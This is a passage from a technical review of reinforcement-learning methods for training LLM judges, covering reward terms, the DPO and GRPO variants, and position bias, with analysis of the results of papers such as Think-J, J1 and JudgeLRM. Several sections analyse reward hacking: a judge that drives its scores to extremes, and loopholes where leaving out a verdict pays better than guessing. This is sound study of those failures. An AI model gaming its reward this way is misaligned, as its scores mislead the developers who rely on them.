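*DAPO* instead discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling new prompts until the batch is full. Adding this to an otherwise complete system raised a model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42% to 50%, the largest single gain among the later additions. But *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that the filter concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty, because the hardest ones rarely produce a mixed group and so drop out. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that the filter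 increased computing costs without improving accuracy. It explains this by saying that filtering can remove the correct answers to a prompt and leave the bad ones, but *DAPO* drops whole groups. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) notes that no filter helps with problems the model never solves, because selection can only move effort to prompts the model can learn from.

All of these results concern mathematics, where a problem far beyond a model's ability yields eight failures and no update. When a pair is far beyond a judge's ability, about four of the eight verdicts will still be correct by chance. Under Bay and Yearick's formula, σ is largest for an even split, so these pairs produce the strongest updates, in mostly random directions. The errors average out over many pairs but add noise, and discarding unanimous groups would give such pairs an even larger share of the batch.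 This follows from the arithmetic, but none of the judge papers measures how much it slows training.

### Preparing the judge

Asking a model that hasn't been trained to judge to reason before its verdict can make it less accurate. Huang and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B scored 68.8% on RewardBench when asked only for a verdict, but 58.8% when asked to explain first. Asking for an explanation made no difference for Qwen2.5-7B. Reinforcement learning can improve poor reasoning only by favouring the better parts of what the judge already writes, which is a reason to teach it a sensible way to judge first.

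Think-J does this with its 707 selected examples and DeepSeek-R1's rationales for them. Most of the rejected pairs were too easy. Judge models got all but 1,496 of the initial pool right in all three tries. In one selected example, a user wants a three-word summary of a text about a budding photographer who hopes to make a career of taking creative photos. The candidates are "Find creative photos" and "Pictures capture moments". DeepSeek-R1 goes back and forth for several paragraphs on whether "find" suggests searching for photos rather than taking them, then briefly explains that the first answer keeps the idea of creativity while the second is generic.

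Huang and colleagues remove the deliberation trace, a step they call clipping. They hypothesize that most judgments depend on one key factor, so the judge needs to identify that factor but doesn't need a detailed step-by-step analysis.

They then compared three ways of preparing Llama-3-8B, each followed by training on HelpSteer2-Preference. The online column shows results from training with GRPO, and the offline column shows results from training on stored comparisons, which the next part explains. All figures are accuracy on RewardBench.

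| Preparation | Then offline training | Then online training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 80.8% |
| Full-length rationales | 81.4% | 78.7% |
| Clipped rationales | 83.2% | 84.1% |

Online training alone brought most of the gain, 12 points over the untrained model. Preparation with clipped rationales added 3.3 points. Preparation with full-length rationales made the judge perform worse than no preparation, but only when online training followed.

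Huang and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that longer reasoning does not improve judging, but the limit on output length may be the cause. Their online training stopped every output at 3,072 tokens, and an output cut off before its verdict received no reward, however sound its reasoning. A judge that had learned to reason at DeepSeek-R1's length would presumably have hit that limit more often. *DAPO* describes the same problem in mathematics, where penalizing cut-off answers made it harder for the model to learn which reasoning was valid. Leaving those answers out of the training signal raised the model's AIME score from 30% to 36%. Huang and colleagues do not report the share of outputs that were cut off, so their experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

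The version Huang and colleagues published at AAAI 2026, a large AI conference, omits the full-length rows from this table. In it, they justify clipping by lower training costs and greater efficiency, a more modest claim that the evidence supports better.

The prepared judge was substantially less accurate when DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same company without R1's training in reasoning, wrote the rationales, or when the examples contained only verdicts. Careful selection of the pairs mattered less. Before any reinforcement learning, Llama-3-8B scored only about one point higher with the 707 selected pairs than with 1,000 random pairs from a clean collection. It scored between those two results, at 76.1%, with 1,000 pairs it had previously misjudged, and only 74.2% with the 1,000 pairs that had the longest rationales. Huang and colleagues attribute this last result to a lack of variety,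 since the longest rationales mostly concerned code and mathematics.

### Training on stored judgments

Offline training, which uses judgments collected beforehand, is simpler than online training and takes less compute. The usual method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO).

DPO needs both a good and a bad judgment of every pair. If the judge is always right about a pair, sampling will never produce the bad one, just as a unanimous group gives GRPO nothing to compare. Huang and colleagues solve this with a second model, the critic. It learns from the same 707 examples as the judge, but its prompt includes the verdict, and its task is to write a rationale that leads there. Training then works as follows:

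1. The judge evaluates a pair and writes a rationale and a verdict.
2. If the verdict is correct, the critic writes a rationale for the opposite verdict, which becomes the bad example.
3. If the verdict is wrong, the critic writes a rationale for the correct one, which becomes the good example.
4. The judge trains on the two together.

With *y*₊ for the good judgment, *y*₋ for the bad one and *x* for the input, the loss to minimise is

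L = −E[ log π(y₊|x) + log S( β·log(π(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x)) − β·log(π(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x)) ) ]

Here π is the probability that the judge gives to a whole judgment, π_ref is the reference model's probability, and S is the function 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which also appears in the Bradley-Terry formula. The first term trains the judge to imitate the good judgment. The second is DPO, which raises the good judgment's probability relative to the bad one's, each measured against the reference model. Without the imitation term, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 83.2% to 81.2%. It was also 81.2% when the examples came from repeated sampling instead of the critic.

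The judge could improve on the training objective partly by avoiding the critic's style rather than by judging better. If the judge is right about three pairs in four, the critic writes the bad example for those three and the good example for only the fourth. The two models share their training data, which should make their styles similar, but Huang and colleagues do not test for this.

Online training scored slightly higher than offline training, with 84.1% against 83.2% for Llama-3-8B and 85.3% against 83.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. The Llama gap is roughly 27 of RewardBench's 3,000 or so pairs, so it could easily be chance. The gap seems larger on the noisier HH-RLHF data, where three rounds of offline training reached 78.9% and the better of the two methods, presumably online training, reached 81.1%. Repeating the offline cycle added 1.6 points over three rounds on HH-RLHF but brought no net gain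 on HelpSteer2-Preference, where the scores were 83.2%, 82.5% and 83.2%. Huang and colleagues nevertheless describe iteration as a further improvement.

J1 provides a second comparison, at a larger scale. It learns online from the same synthetic pairs that EvalPlanner, the judge from *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, used with DPO. Whitehouse and colleagues give these scores for the two judges with 70 billion parameters:

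| Benchmark | EvalPlanner (offline) | J1 (online) |
|---|---|---|
| PPE, both halves | 67.9% | 69.6% |
| RewardBench | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| RM-Bench | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| JudgeBench | 56.6% | 60.0% |
| FollowBenchEval | 65.4% | 69.3% |

The last benchmark tests whether a judge can tell which answer follows complex instructions. J1 leads on four of the five benchmarks, by 0.6 to 3.9 points.

The two judges differ in more than their training algorithm. EvalPlanner writes a plan before it evaluates the answers, and J1 is trained on every pair in both orders. Tests on the smaller judges suggest that neither difference explains the whole gap. When Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 with a prompt in EvalPlanner's style, its average barely changed. When they trained it on each pair in only one random order, it scored 58.3% on PPE Correctness with the answers in their original order, still well above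 EvalPlanner's 53.0%. Online learning is therefore a likely cause of the improvement, and it apparently matters more for small models than for large ones.

### PPO, Reinforce++ and GRPO

Huang and colleagues also compared three online algorithms on HelpSteer2-Preference: PPO, which uses a value model, and GRPO and Reinforce++, which do not. For Llama-3-8B, the preprint reports 73.2% with PPO and 84.1% with each of the others. For Qwen2.5-7B, it reports 79.8% with PPO, 84.5% with Reinforce++ and 85.3% with GRPO. Huang and colleagues conclude that a value model makes training less stable and is unnecessary for generating text.

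That table appears to contain two copying errors. For Llama, GRPO and Reinforce++ have identical scores overall and in all four RewardBench categories, which would be unlikely for two separately trained models. For Qwen, every figure for PPO matches the row for supervised fine-tuning with rationales in another table.

The AAAI version corrects one of them, giving Reinforce++ slightly different category scores for Llama and an overall score of 84.0%. The Qwen row for PPO still repeats the row for supervised fine-tuning, so the evidence against PPO comes only from Llama.

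Even for Llama, the result is weak evidence about PPO in general. The PPO judge scored 73.2%, below the 76.5% the same model reached after imitating the 707 examples, and its chat score was 70.4%, compared with 91.8% after imitation. If PPO training started from the imitation-trained judge, as GRPO's did, it made the judge worse, which suggests that the run went wrong, perhaps because of its settings. Huang and colleagues report no attempt to tune PPO further.

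The two algorithms also got different amounts of training. GRPO trained for ten passes through the data with eight rollouts per pair. Reinforce++ trained for five passes with four rollouts per pair, so it made a quarter as many judgments, and its learning rate was three times as high. It still came within a point of GRPO on both models. These results give no reason to prefer GRPO for accuracy, and Reinforce++ may well need less compute.

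Later judges mostly adapt GRPO to problems specific to judging. *JudgePanel* (2026) standardises several rewards separately before adding them, and *J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) changes the algorithm to counter position bias.

### Exploration and the length of reasoning

J1's judges wrote fairly little, although DeepSeek-R1 had made long deliberation popular. The pairwise judges produced about 500 tokens, and the pointwise judge produced only 300 to 400 because it had no second answer to discuss.

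Whitehouse and colleagues also tried an entropy bonus, an extra term that rewards the judge for varying its word choices, to stop it from settling on one way of reasoning too early. The judge's outputs became longer and more repetitive, and its scores fell on all six benchmarks, by 0.3 to 5.9 points. Most of these drops are small enough that each could be due to chance, but a drop on all six benchmarks is more convincing.

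Huang and colleagues chose not to reward longer reasoning because they had seen no reliable gain in accuracy from it. In their appendix, however, they seem to take the opposite view. They note that outputs grew steadily during GRPO training and suggest that more detailed reasoning was making the judge more accurate. But many other things about the judge changed over the same period, so the parallel rise in length and accuracy does not show that one caused the other.

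Another reason for growth in length is GRPO's formula, in which the factor 1/|oᵢ| divides each rollout's influence evenly among its tokens. If two rollouts both end in the wrong verdict, one after 250 tokens and one after 1,000, each token of the longer one receives a quarter of the penalty that each token of the shorter one does. *DAPO* argues that this penalizes long, low-quality text too little, and reports that it led to an unhealthy increase in length. It instead gives every token in the batch equal weight. In the mathematics experiments, this raised accuracy only from 41% to 42%, but made the growth in length more controlled. Neither Huang et al. nor Whitehouse et al. report a similar test on judges.

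## Rewards for format, preference strength and scores

The verdict reward is the same for every correct verdict, whether one answer is slightly better or far better. It is also 0 for both a wrong choice and an output that a program cannot read. Designers add terms to the reward to distinguish these cases. They also want the judge's scores to show how much better one answer is, because developers need that information when they rank many answers or train another model.

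Extra reward terms can also provide a training signal when all eight verdicts on a pair are correct, or all are wrong, because they can still distinguish the rollouts by format or scores. What the judge learns from that pair then depends only on the extra terms.

In Think-J, Huang and colleagues add two terms:

r = r_verdict + w_f · r_format + w_s · r_strength

Here w_f and w_s are weights. The format term is 0 for a well-formed output and −0.5 for a malformed one. The strength term concerns how strongly the judge prefers its chosen answer.

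### Format

When w_f is 1 and there is no strength term, the reward is 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a readable but wrong verdict and −0.5 for a malformed output. The reward for JURIST, the small code judge, uses different numbers but ranks the three outcomes in the same order.

The format term matters most when the judge gets a pair wrong every time. Suppose six of eight rollouts end in a readable but wrong verdict and two are malformed. With the format term, the readable rollouts each get an advantage of +0.58 and the malformed ones −1.73, so the judge learns to finish its outputs properly. This also makes the six wrong rationales more likely.

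kalomaze, who blogs under that name about training a judge with GRPO, avoids this side effect by paying a format bonus only when the verdict is correct. A wrong verdict then earns the same whatever its format. The drawback is that a group without a correct verdict teaches the judge nothing about format.

Huang and colleagues tested three weights for the format term. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench. The Qwen2.5-7B figures come from the AAAI version of the paper, where they replace the Llama results.

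| Weight of format term | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.5% | 84.1% | 85.3% |
| 0.5 | 90.3% | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| 0 | 79.4% | 80.3% | 81.6% |

The middle Llama figure is probably a copying error, because it matches the result for offline training in all four RewardBench categories. The Qwen2.5-7B column may not be fully independent of the Llama results, since four of the 16 category scores in its altered settings are identical to the Llama scores they replaced. Still, removing the format term lowered accuracy for all three models.

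The largest model lost the most, scoring 79.4%, which is below the untrained Qwen2.5-32B's 86.5%. Its accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 92.0% to 67.3%, while its accuracy on chat fell only from 96.7% to 92.9%. One possible reason is that judgments about mathematics and code tend to be long, so they are more likely to hit the output limit before the verdict. Huang and colleagues do not report how many outputs were malformed, so the drop could reflect missing verdicts more than poor judgment.

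Whitehouse and colleagues found no such benefit in J1 when they tried a reward for putting the reasoning between the right tags. Five of the six benchmark scores fell by 0.1 to 1.7 points, and the sixth, FollowBenchEval, rose by 1.0. These changes are small enough to be due to chance.

Neither paper explains the difference, but the training setups suggest a reason. J1 already has to put a letter in a marked place to earn any reward, so a tag around the reasoning adds little. Of the three Think-J judges in this experiment, only the Qwen2.5-32B judge was trained with a strength term, and it had to state both a verdict and a strength. It lost 11 points without the format term, while the other two lost less than four.

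The strength term may have encouraged malformed outputs. If the judge loses reward for misjudging the strength but not for omitting a readable strength, then a malformed output earns more than a wrong verdict with the wrong strength. The format penalty would remove that advantage. This is an inference that depends on how the code scores a missing strength, which neither version of the paper specifies.

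### Penalties for wrong verdicts

Whitehouse and colleagues tried a negative reward for wrong verdicts, which can create a similar loophole. J1 averaged 60.4% over the six benchmarks with this reward and 61.5% without it. The largest drop was on FollowBenchEval, from 48.3% to 42.0%, or about 13 of its 205 pairs.

Under GRPO, the penalty changes nothing as long as every output contains a verdict. But suppose that some outputs contain none and earn 0. A judge that is right with probability *p* then expects

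*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

from giving a verdict, and 0 from giving none. On a pair that it gets right only 30% of the time, a verdict earns −0.4 on average, so the judge does better by leaving it out. Under the plain verdict reward, by contrast, a guess can never earn less than silence. Whitehouse and colleagues do not specify what an unreadable output earned, so this may not have happened in J1. A designer who wants to punish wrong verdicts can avoid the problem by punishing unreadable outputs more.

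### Preference strength

For the strength term, the Think-J judge ends its output with a sentence such as "Response (a) is better, and the preference strength is 2", where 1 means slightly better and 3 means much better. The program compares this number with a strength label. For datasets without such labels, Huang and colleagues suggest training a scalar reward model and using the gap between its scores for the two answers. A fixed program still computes the reward in that case, but a trained model supplies part of the label.

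Both versions of the paper give the formula as

r_strength = |s_pred − s_label|

This term appears to have the wrong sign. If the label is 1, a judge that answers 1 gets a reward of 0 and one that answers 3 gets a reward of 2, so the term would reward the judge for misjudging the strength of the preference. It would need a minus sign to serve its stated purpose of helping the judge perceive the relative quality of the answers. The README published with Huang and colleagues' code names the reward function but does not give its formula, so it does not show which sign they used.

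The results on RewardBench depend heavily on the weight:

| Weight of strength term | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.5% | 84.1% | 85.3% |
| 0.2 | 90.5% | 81.3% | 84.5% |
| 0.5 | 74.8% | 73.7% | 78.3% |

At 0.2 the term helped only the largest model, almost entirely by raising its accuracy on reasoning questions from 87.7% to 92.0%. Huang and colleagues hypothesize that the larger model can learn how preference strength relates to the verdict, while the extra task confuses smaller models. A one-point overall gain from a single training run is weak evidence for this explanation.

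The collapse at a weight of 0.5 may have a simpler explanation. The judge can misstate the strength by at most 2, so the strength term can change the reward by at most 2 × 0.5 = 1, the same as the reward for a correct verdict. With the minus sign, a correct verdict with the strength off by 2 gets 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong verdict with the right strength. With the printed sign, a wrong verdict with the strength off by 2 gets 1, the same as a correct verdict with the right strength. Either way, a correct verdict no longer guarantees a higher reward than a wrong one. At a weight of 0.2, a correct verdict always gets at least 0.6 more than a wrong one.

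The formula also ignores which answer the judge prefers. If answer A is much better and the judge writes that B is much better, the strengths match perfectly. On a scale from −3 for one answer to +3 for the other, this would be the largest possible error.

### Paying for a wide margin

Huang and colleagues chose the three-point scale after a more ambitious reward failed. They wanted the judge to give each answer its own quality score, which is more useful for training other models. The judge therefore ended with two numbers, such as 30 and 50, and its reward included a term based on the gap between them. The preprint prints this term as

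r_margin = −|s₁ − s₂| if the verdict is correct, and +|s₁ − s₂| if it is wrong

The results show that the signs in the printed formula are reversed. Under that formula, a judge that usually picks the better answer would do best to give nearly equal scores, and extreme scores would raise its reward only if it chose the worse answer on purpose. But the scores went to extremes while accuracy stayed above 80%, which fits a reward that increases with the score gap when the verdict is correct and decreases with it when the verdict is wrong.

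With the signs corrected, let *d* be the gap and *p* the chance that the judge picks the better answer. The expected margin reward is

*p* · *d* − (1 − *p*) · *d* = (2*p* − 1) · *d*

A judge that is right 60% of the time has an expected reward of 0.2 × 20 = 4 from scores of 30 and 50, and 0.2 × 100 = 20 from scores of 0 and 100. For any *p* above one half, each extra point of gap adds to the expected reward, so the widest available gap is always best. A judge that is right 51% of the time therefore maximizes its expected reward by giving the same 0 and 100 as one that is right 99% of the time, and the scores contain no more information than the verdict.

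GRPO would push the judge toward larger score gaps even on pairs that it always gets right. Suppose that four rollouts all choose correctly, with gaps of 20, 40, 60 and 80. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Training makes the rationale behind the smallest gap less likely, however sound it is, because the other rollouts gave larger gaps.

Huang and colleagues observed this, reporting that the assigned scores "were always driven to extreme values (e.g., 0 or 100)" and that none of the formulas they tried fixed the problem effectively. This is a clear case of reward hacking with a rule instead of a trained reward model, since the program computed the reward exactly as designed and the judge found the easiest way to raise it.

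With the margin reward, accuracy on RewardBench also fell, from 85.3% to 82.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. The preprint reports a similar fall for Llama-3-8B, from 84.1% to 81.3%, but the scores behind the 81.3% are identical in all four categories to those for Llama with a strength weight of 0.2. At least one of the two sets must be a copying error. The AAAI version omits both the Llama weight tests and the appendix on the margin reward, so it can't be used to tell which is wrong. The evidence that the margin reward reduces accuracy therefore comes mainly from Qwen2.5-7B, and the evidence that a small strength term hurts Llama is equally uncertain.

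Huang and colleagues believe that a fix requires preference data with absolute scores. That may be right if the aim is to measure quality, but if the gap only has to express confidence, an ordinary preference label is enough in principle. Suppose the judge states a probability *q* that its verdict is correct, and earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² if it is and 1 − *q*² if it is not. This is a form of the Brier score used in forecasting. A judge that is right 60% of the time has an expected reward of 0.76 if it states 60%, but only 0.60 if it states 100%. Exaggerating lowers the expected reward because the penalty grows with the square of the error. GRPO's standardisation could distort this incentive, and Huang and colleagues do not list the formulas they tried, so it is unknown whether this one would have worked in Think-J.

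### Matching reference scores

The margin reward was modelled on JudgeLRM, whose reward also pays for a wide gap but compares the gap with reference scores. Chen and colleagues train this judge on the JudgeLM dataset, in which GPT-4 scored 100,000 pairs of answers. No person has to score anything, but the judge learns to reproduce another model's numbers. Its reward is the sum of four terms:

| Term | Reward |
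|---|---|
| Format | 1 if all tags are correct and in order; −0.5 if a score is not a whole number from 1 to 10; −1 for severe errors |
| Relation | 2 if the scores put the answers in the same order as the reference scores; −1.5 otherwise |
| Absolute | 1 if both scores match the reference; 0.6 if the order is right and the two errors add up to at most 2; 0 otherwise |
| Confidence | 0.2 if the order is right and the gap is at least as wide as the reference gap; 0 otherwise |

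The confidence term has a milder form of the margin reward's weakness. It adds 0.2 for a wide gap in the right order but subtracts nothing for one in the wrong order, so a judge has as much incentive to give a wide gap when it is unsure as when it is sure. However, widening the gap beyond the reference gap adds no further reward. Exaggeration can also lower the reward by up to 1 by moving the scores away from the reference.

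In one of the paper's examples, a user wants study notes on US history. The first answer repeats that the country's history was "tumultuous and tumultuous", and the second lists dated events. The trained judge scored them 2 and 9. A judge trained by supervised fine-tuning gave both a 5, though all three human annotators preferred the second. The annotators recorded only which answer was better, so their labels support scoring the second answer higher but can't show whether the gap should be seven points.

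Chen and colleagues tested the two smaller terms, the absolute and confidence rewards, by removing them together. The judge's F1 score on PandaLM, a test set of about 1,000 human-labelled pairs, fell from 75.05 to 70.36. (F1 combines how often the judge's choices of each kind are right with how many cases of that kind it finds.) Chen and colleagues conclude that these terms are important, but PandaLM allows ties, and when they left out the tied pairs, roughly a tenth of the set, F1 fell only from 83.47 to 82.44. Accuracy on the remaining pairs differed by only about ten pairs. Most of the measured benefit therefore seems to come from handling ties, and the experiment cannot show which of the two terms provides it.

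In JudgeLRM, Chen and colleagues also tested a reward for longer reasoning. They added 0.2 for a rationale of more than 120 tokens and subtracted 1 if the output hit the token limit. F1 fell from 75.05 to 71.34, and they conclude that encouraging verbosity does not help. However, the share of verdicts that agreed with the human labels stayed at 78.28%, so the longer rationales changed only how the errors were spread over wins, losses and ties.

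Two later judges have no bonus for wide gaps at all. *DramaChain Bench* (2026) trains a judge of short AI-generated dramas on human scores from 1 to 5. For each quality it rates, the main reward is

1 − |*s* − *s**| / 4

where *s* is the judge's score and *s** the human one. If people gave a 4, the judge earns 1 for a 4, 0.75 for a 5 and 0.25 for a 1. Moving to the end of the scale pays only when the human score is there too. A format term with a weight of 0.2 and a term for identifying defects, with a weight of 0.3, complete the reward. The price of this safety is that people have to score the training examples, which rule-based training was supposed to avoid.

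*RubricRM* (2026), a judge for generated and edited images, uses a reward based on the gap between two images' scores instead of on single scores. The judge rates both images on several dimensions. For each dimension, the reward depends on whether the judge gives the higher score to the same image as the reference does, and on how closely the size of its gap matches the reference gap. The rule treats reversed preferences, mistaken ties and gaps of the wrong size as separate kinds of error. It serves the same purpose as Think-J's strength term, but also accounts for which image is preferred.

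### Paying only for the right order

Designers can also ask for scores and ignore their size. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a version of J1 that gives both answers a score from 0 to 10. It earns 1 if the better answer has the higher score and 0 otherwise, so scores of 7.1 and 7.0 earn as much as 10 and 0. In another version, the judge writes two scores and a verdict, and only the verdict counts. (A pointwise version scores the two answers in separate prompts.)

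The table compares the two versions with the standard J1, all with 8 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Verdict only | Scores only | Scores and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 60.3% | 60.7% | 59.7% |
| PPE Correctness | 59.2% | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench | 85.7% | 85.8% | 85.1% |
| JudgeBench | 42.0% | 41.7% | 41.4% |
| RM-Bench | 73.4% | 72.3% | 71.5% |
| FollowBenchEval | 48.3% | 46.3% | 41.0% |

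Asking for scores alone barely changes accuracy and lets developers rank several answers. Asking for both slightly worsens results on most benchmarks, though the largest drop is about 15 pairs on the small FollowBenchEval.

Even without a margin reward, the pairwise judge's scores clustered around a few values, and the gaps between the two answers' scores were larger than the pointwise judge's. Whitehouse and colleagues attribute this to the pairwise judge seeing both answers at once, which makes them easier to tell apart. Random sampling may also contribute. Suppose each score varies between rollouts with a standard deviation of one point. An average gap of 1 then gives the right order 76% of the time, and an average gap of 4 does so 99.8% of the time. A reward for correct order can therefore widen gaps indirectly, but this incentive almost disappears once the judge rarely reverses the order.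 The margin reward keeps increasing with the gap up to the largest gap the scale allows.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, extend the reward for order to longer lists. They train one model both to answer questions and to judge answers. As a judge, it reads N answers in one prompt and scores them all. Its reward is Kendall's τ (tau), a standard measure of agreement between two rankings:

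τ = (C − D) / (N(N − 1)/2)

C is the number of pairs that the scores put in the right order, D is the number in the wrong order, and the denominator is the total number of pairs. τ is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a completely reversed one. Suppose the model scores four answers, listed from best to worst, 9, 6, 7 and 2. Five of the six pairs are in the right order and one is reversed, so τ is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Scores of 90, 60, 70 and 20 would give the same τ.

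For two answers without a tie, τ is either +1 or −1, and after GRPO standardises the rewards, it is equivalent to the verdict reward. Longer lists provide more information. A judge that guesses has only a 1 in 24 chance of ranking four answers perfectly. Partly correct rankings also receive different rewards, so fewer groups should have identical rewards.

URPO's results do not show how much the τ reward contributes. Its best-known score is 85.15 on RewardBench, against 83.55 for a separate judge model trained only on preference data. Lu and colleagues credit the gain to the mathematics and programming problems URPO was also trained on. Without any preference data, URPO scored 62.39. The abstract also reports 44.84 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, but that score is for a model trained on a different data mixture. The model that scored 85.15 on RewardBench scored only 31.43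 on AlpacaEval.

Kendall's τ ignores the size of the scores, which leaves a gap in URPO's design because the same scores later become rewards for the model's answers. Multiplying all the scores by ten makes no difference, since GRPO standardises them, but changing their relative spacing does. If the model scores three of its answers 9, 8 and 2, the middle one gets an advantage of +0.54 and becomes more likely. If it scores them 9, 3 and 2, the middle one gets −0.54 and becomes less likely. The ranking is the same in both cases, so Kendall's τ can't train the model to use the right spacing.

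### How much exaggeration can earn

These rules treat extreme scores differently. For example, suppose the reference scores for a pair are 7 and 5, and the judge uses the correct format and a scale of 1 to 10. The margin column uses the corrected signs and excludes the verdict reward.

| Judge's scores | Margin reward | JudgeLRM | J1, scores only | URPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 5 | +2 | 4.2 | 1 | +1 |
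| 8 and 4 | +4 | 3.8 | 1 | +1 |
| 10 and 1 | +9 | 3.2 | 1 | +1 |
| 5 and 7 | −2 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |

Only the margin reward increases as the scores become more extreme. The J1 and URPO rewards stay the same, and the JudgeLRM reward decreases because the scores move away from the reference.

JudgeLRM's protection against exaggerated scores is weaker for pairs on which the judge cannot get close to the reference scores. Scores of 4 and 3 earn 3.0, while 10 and 1 earn 3.2 because of the confidence term. This difference of 0.2 can affect the update as much as the 3.5 that separates the right order from the wrong one, because GRPO standardises the rewards within each group. If all eight rollouts have the right order, and four earn 3.2 and four earn 3.0, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for four correct and four wrong verdicts under the verdict reward. Capping the bonus limits the extra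 reward for exaggerating, but does not weaken the update when the bonus is the only difference between the rollouts' rewards.

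## Rewards for giving the same verdict in either order

The rewards described so far each depend on a single prompt, so they don't reflect whether a judge contradicts itself when it sees the same two answers in the opposite order. If the judge picks A in both orders, it has preferred a different answer each time, and one of the verdicts must be wrong. Researchers call this a verdict flip.

Judges often flip their verdict when the order of the answers is reversed. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on 1,200 pairs each, without allowing ties, and found flip rates from 24% (OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1). A judge choosing at random would flip on half the pairs, so distinguishing guessing from position bias also requires looking at the direction of the flips. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever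 summary came second 794 times and whichever came first once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was more even, at 68 to 38. Earlier studies mostly found a preference for the first answer, so a correction that suits one judge may make another worse. Pan and colleagues report that the bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality.

A developer can run the judge in both orders and keep only the verdicts that agree, but this doubles the number of judge calls and leaves pairs with conflicting verdicts undecided. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave inconsistent judgments on 76% of the 1,120 pairs tested in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025).

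Reinforcement learning on verdicts doesn't reliably stop a judge from favoring a response because of its position. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter judge from *Reward Reasoning Model* on PPE's instruction-following pairs. The judge scored 75.8% with the responses in one order and 46.2 points lower in the other, an average of about 53%. On another instruction-following benchmark, the score of an RM-R1 judge of the same size changed by 11.9 points when the order was switched.

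### What each reward pays for guessing

Let *p*₁ be the chance that a judge is right when the better answer comes first, and *p*₂ the chance when it comes second. If the training data contains both orders equally often, the average verdict reward is

(*p*₁ + *p*₂) / 2

Whitehouse and colleagues tried a stricter rule for J1, the consistency reward, which pays 1 only if the judge is right in both orders. If the two verdicts are independent samples, the average reward is

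*p*₁ · *p*₂

| Judge | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | Verdict reward | Consistency reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "A" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Leans toward the first answer | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| Equally accurate in both orders | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 |

The verdict reward is the same for the first two judges, as it is for the last two. Let *m* be a judge's average accuracy and *d* its lean toward the first place, so that *p*₁ = *m* + *d* and *p*₂ = *m* − *d*. The verdict reward is then *m*, whatever the lean, while the stricter consistency reward is *m*² − *d*². The consistency reward also rises more when a judge improves in its weaker order. For the judge in the third row, one extra point of accuracy when the better answer is second adds 0.9 points to this reward, compared with 0.5 when the better answer is first.

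Balancing the order of the answers matters even under the plain rule. If the better answer came first in 60% of the training pairs, a judge that always answered "A" would earn an average reward of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

Under GRPO, neither reward can correct a judge's bias toward "A" unless the judge sometimes answers "B", because GRPO updates the model only when rewards differ within a group of rollouts. If the judge always answers "A", its rollouts are all correct for one order and all wrong for the other, so the verdict reward doesn't vary within either group. The consistency reward is 0 for every rollout, so it produces no update either.

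### What the consistency reward did for J1

To apply the rule, Whitehouse and colleagues put both orders of each pair in the same training batch. The table shows their results for judges with 8 billion parameters on PPE Correctness. The "right in both orders" column is position-consistent accuracy.

| Training | Right in original order | Right in swapped order | Right in both orders | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
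| None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 54.7% | 54.1% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| Verdict reward, one random order per pair | 58.3% | 57.6% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Verdict reward, both orders | 59.2% | 58.4% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Consistency reward | 58.4% | 58.2% | 43.9% | 28.7% |

Showing the judge both orders did not reduce flips on this benchmark. The consistency reward cut them by 8 points and raised position-consistent accuracy by 4.8 points, but accuracy in the original order fell from 59.2% to 58.4%.

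On JudgeBench, by contrast, most of the improvement came from training on both orders, which raised position-consistent accuracy from 36.6% to 42.0%. The consistency reward added another 3.4 points, or 12 of the 350 pairs. The judge trained with that reward was right on 52.3% of pairs in one order and 64.6% in the other, so it probably still had some preference for one position.

Using a larger model helped more than rewarding consistent verdicts did. J1 with 70 billion parameters, trained on both orders with the plain verdict reward, was right in both orders on 61.2% of the PPE Correctness pairs and changed its verdict when the order changed on 21.9%.

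### Comparing rollouts across the two orders

J4R changes GRPO instead of the reward. Xu and colleagues found that judges contradict themselves more on harder tasks, and interpret this as guessing. Putting each pair in the training data twice is a common remedy, but ordinary GRPO treats the two prompts as unrelated and calculates a separate average for each. Their algorithm, Equivalent Initial State GRPO, treats them as two versions of one problem:

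1. The judge writes 16 rollouts for each order, 32 in all.
2. A program pays each rollout 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, then adds 0.5 for correct format or subtracts 0.5 for incorrect format.
3. The program calculates two advantages for each rollout, one relative to the 16 in the same order and one relative to all 32.
4. It adds the two advantages together and updates the judge on the prompt that produced the rollout.

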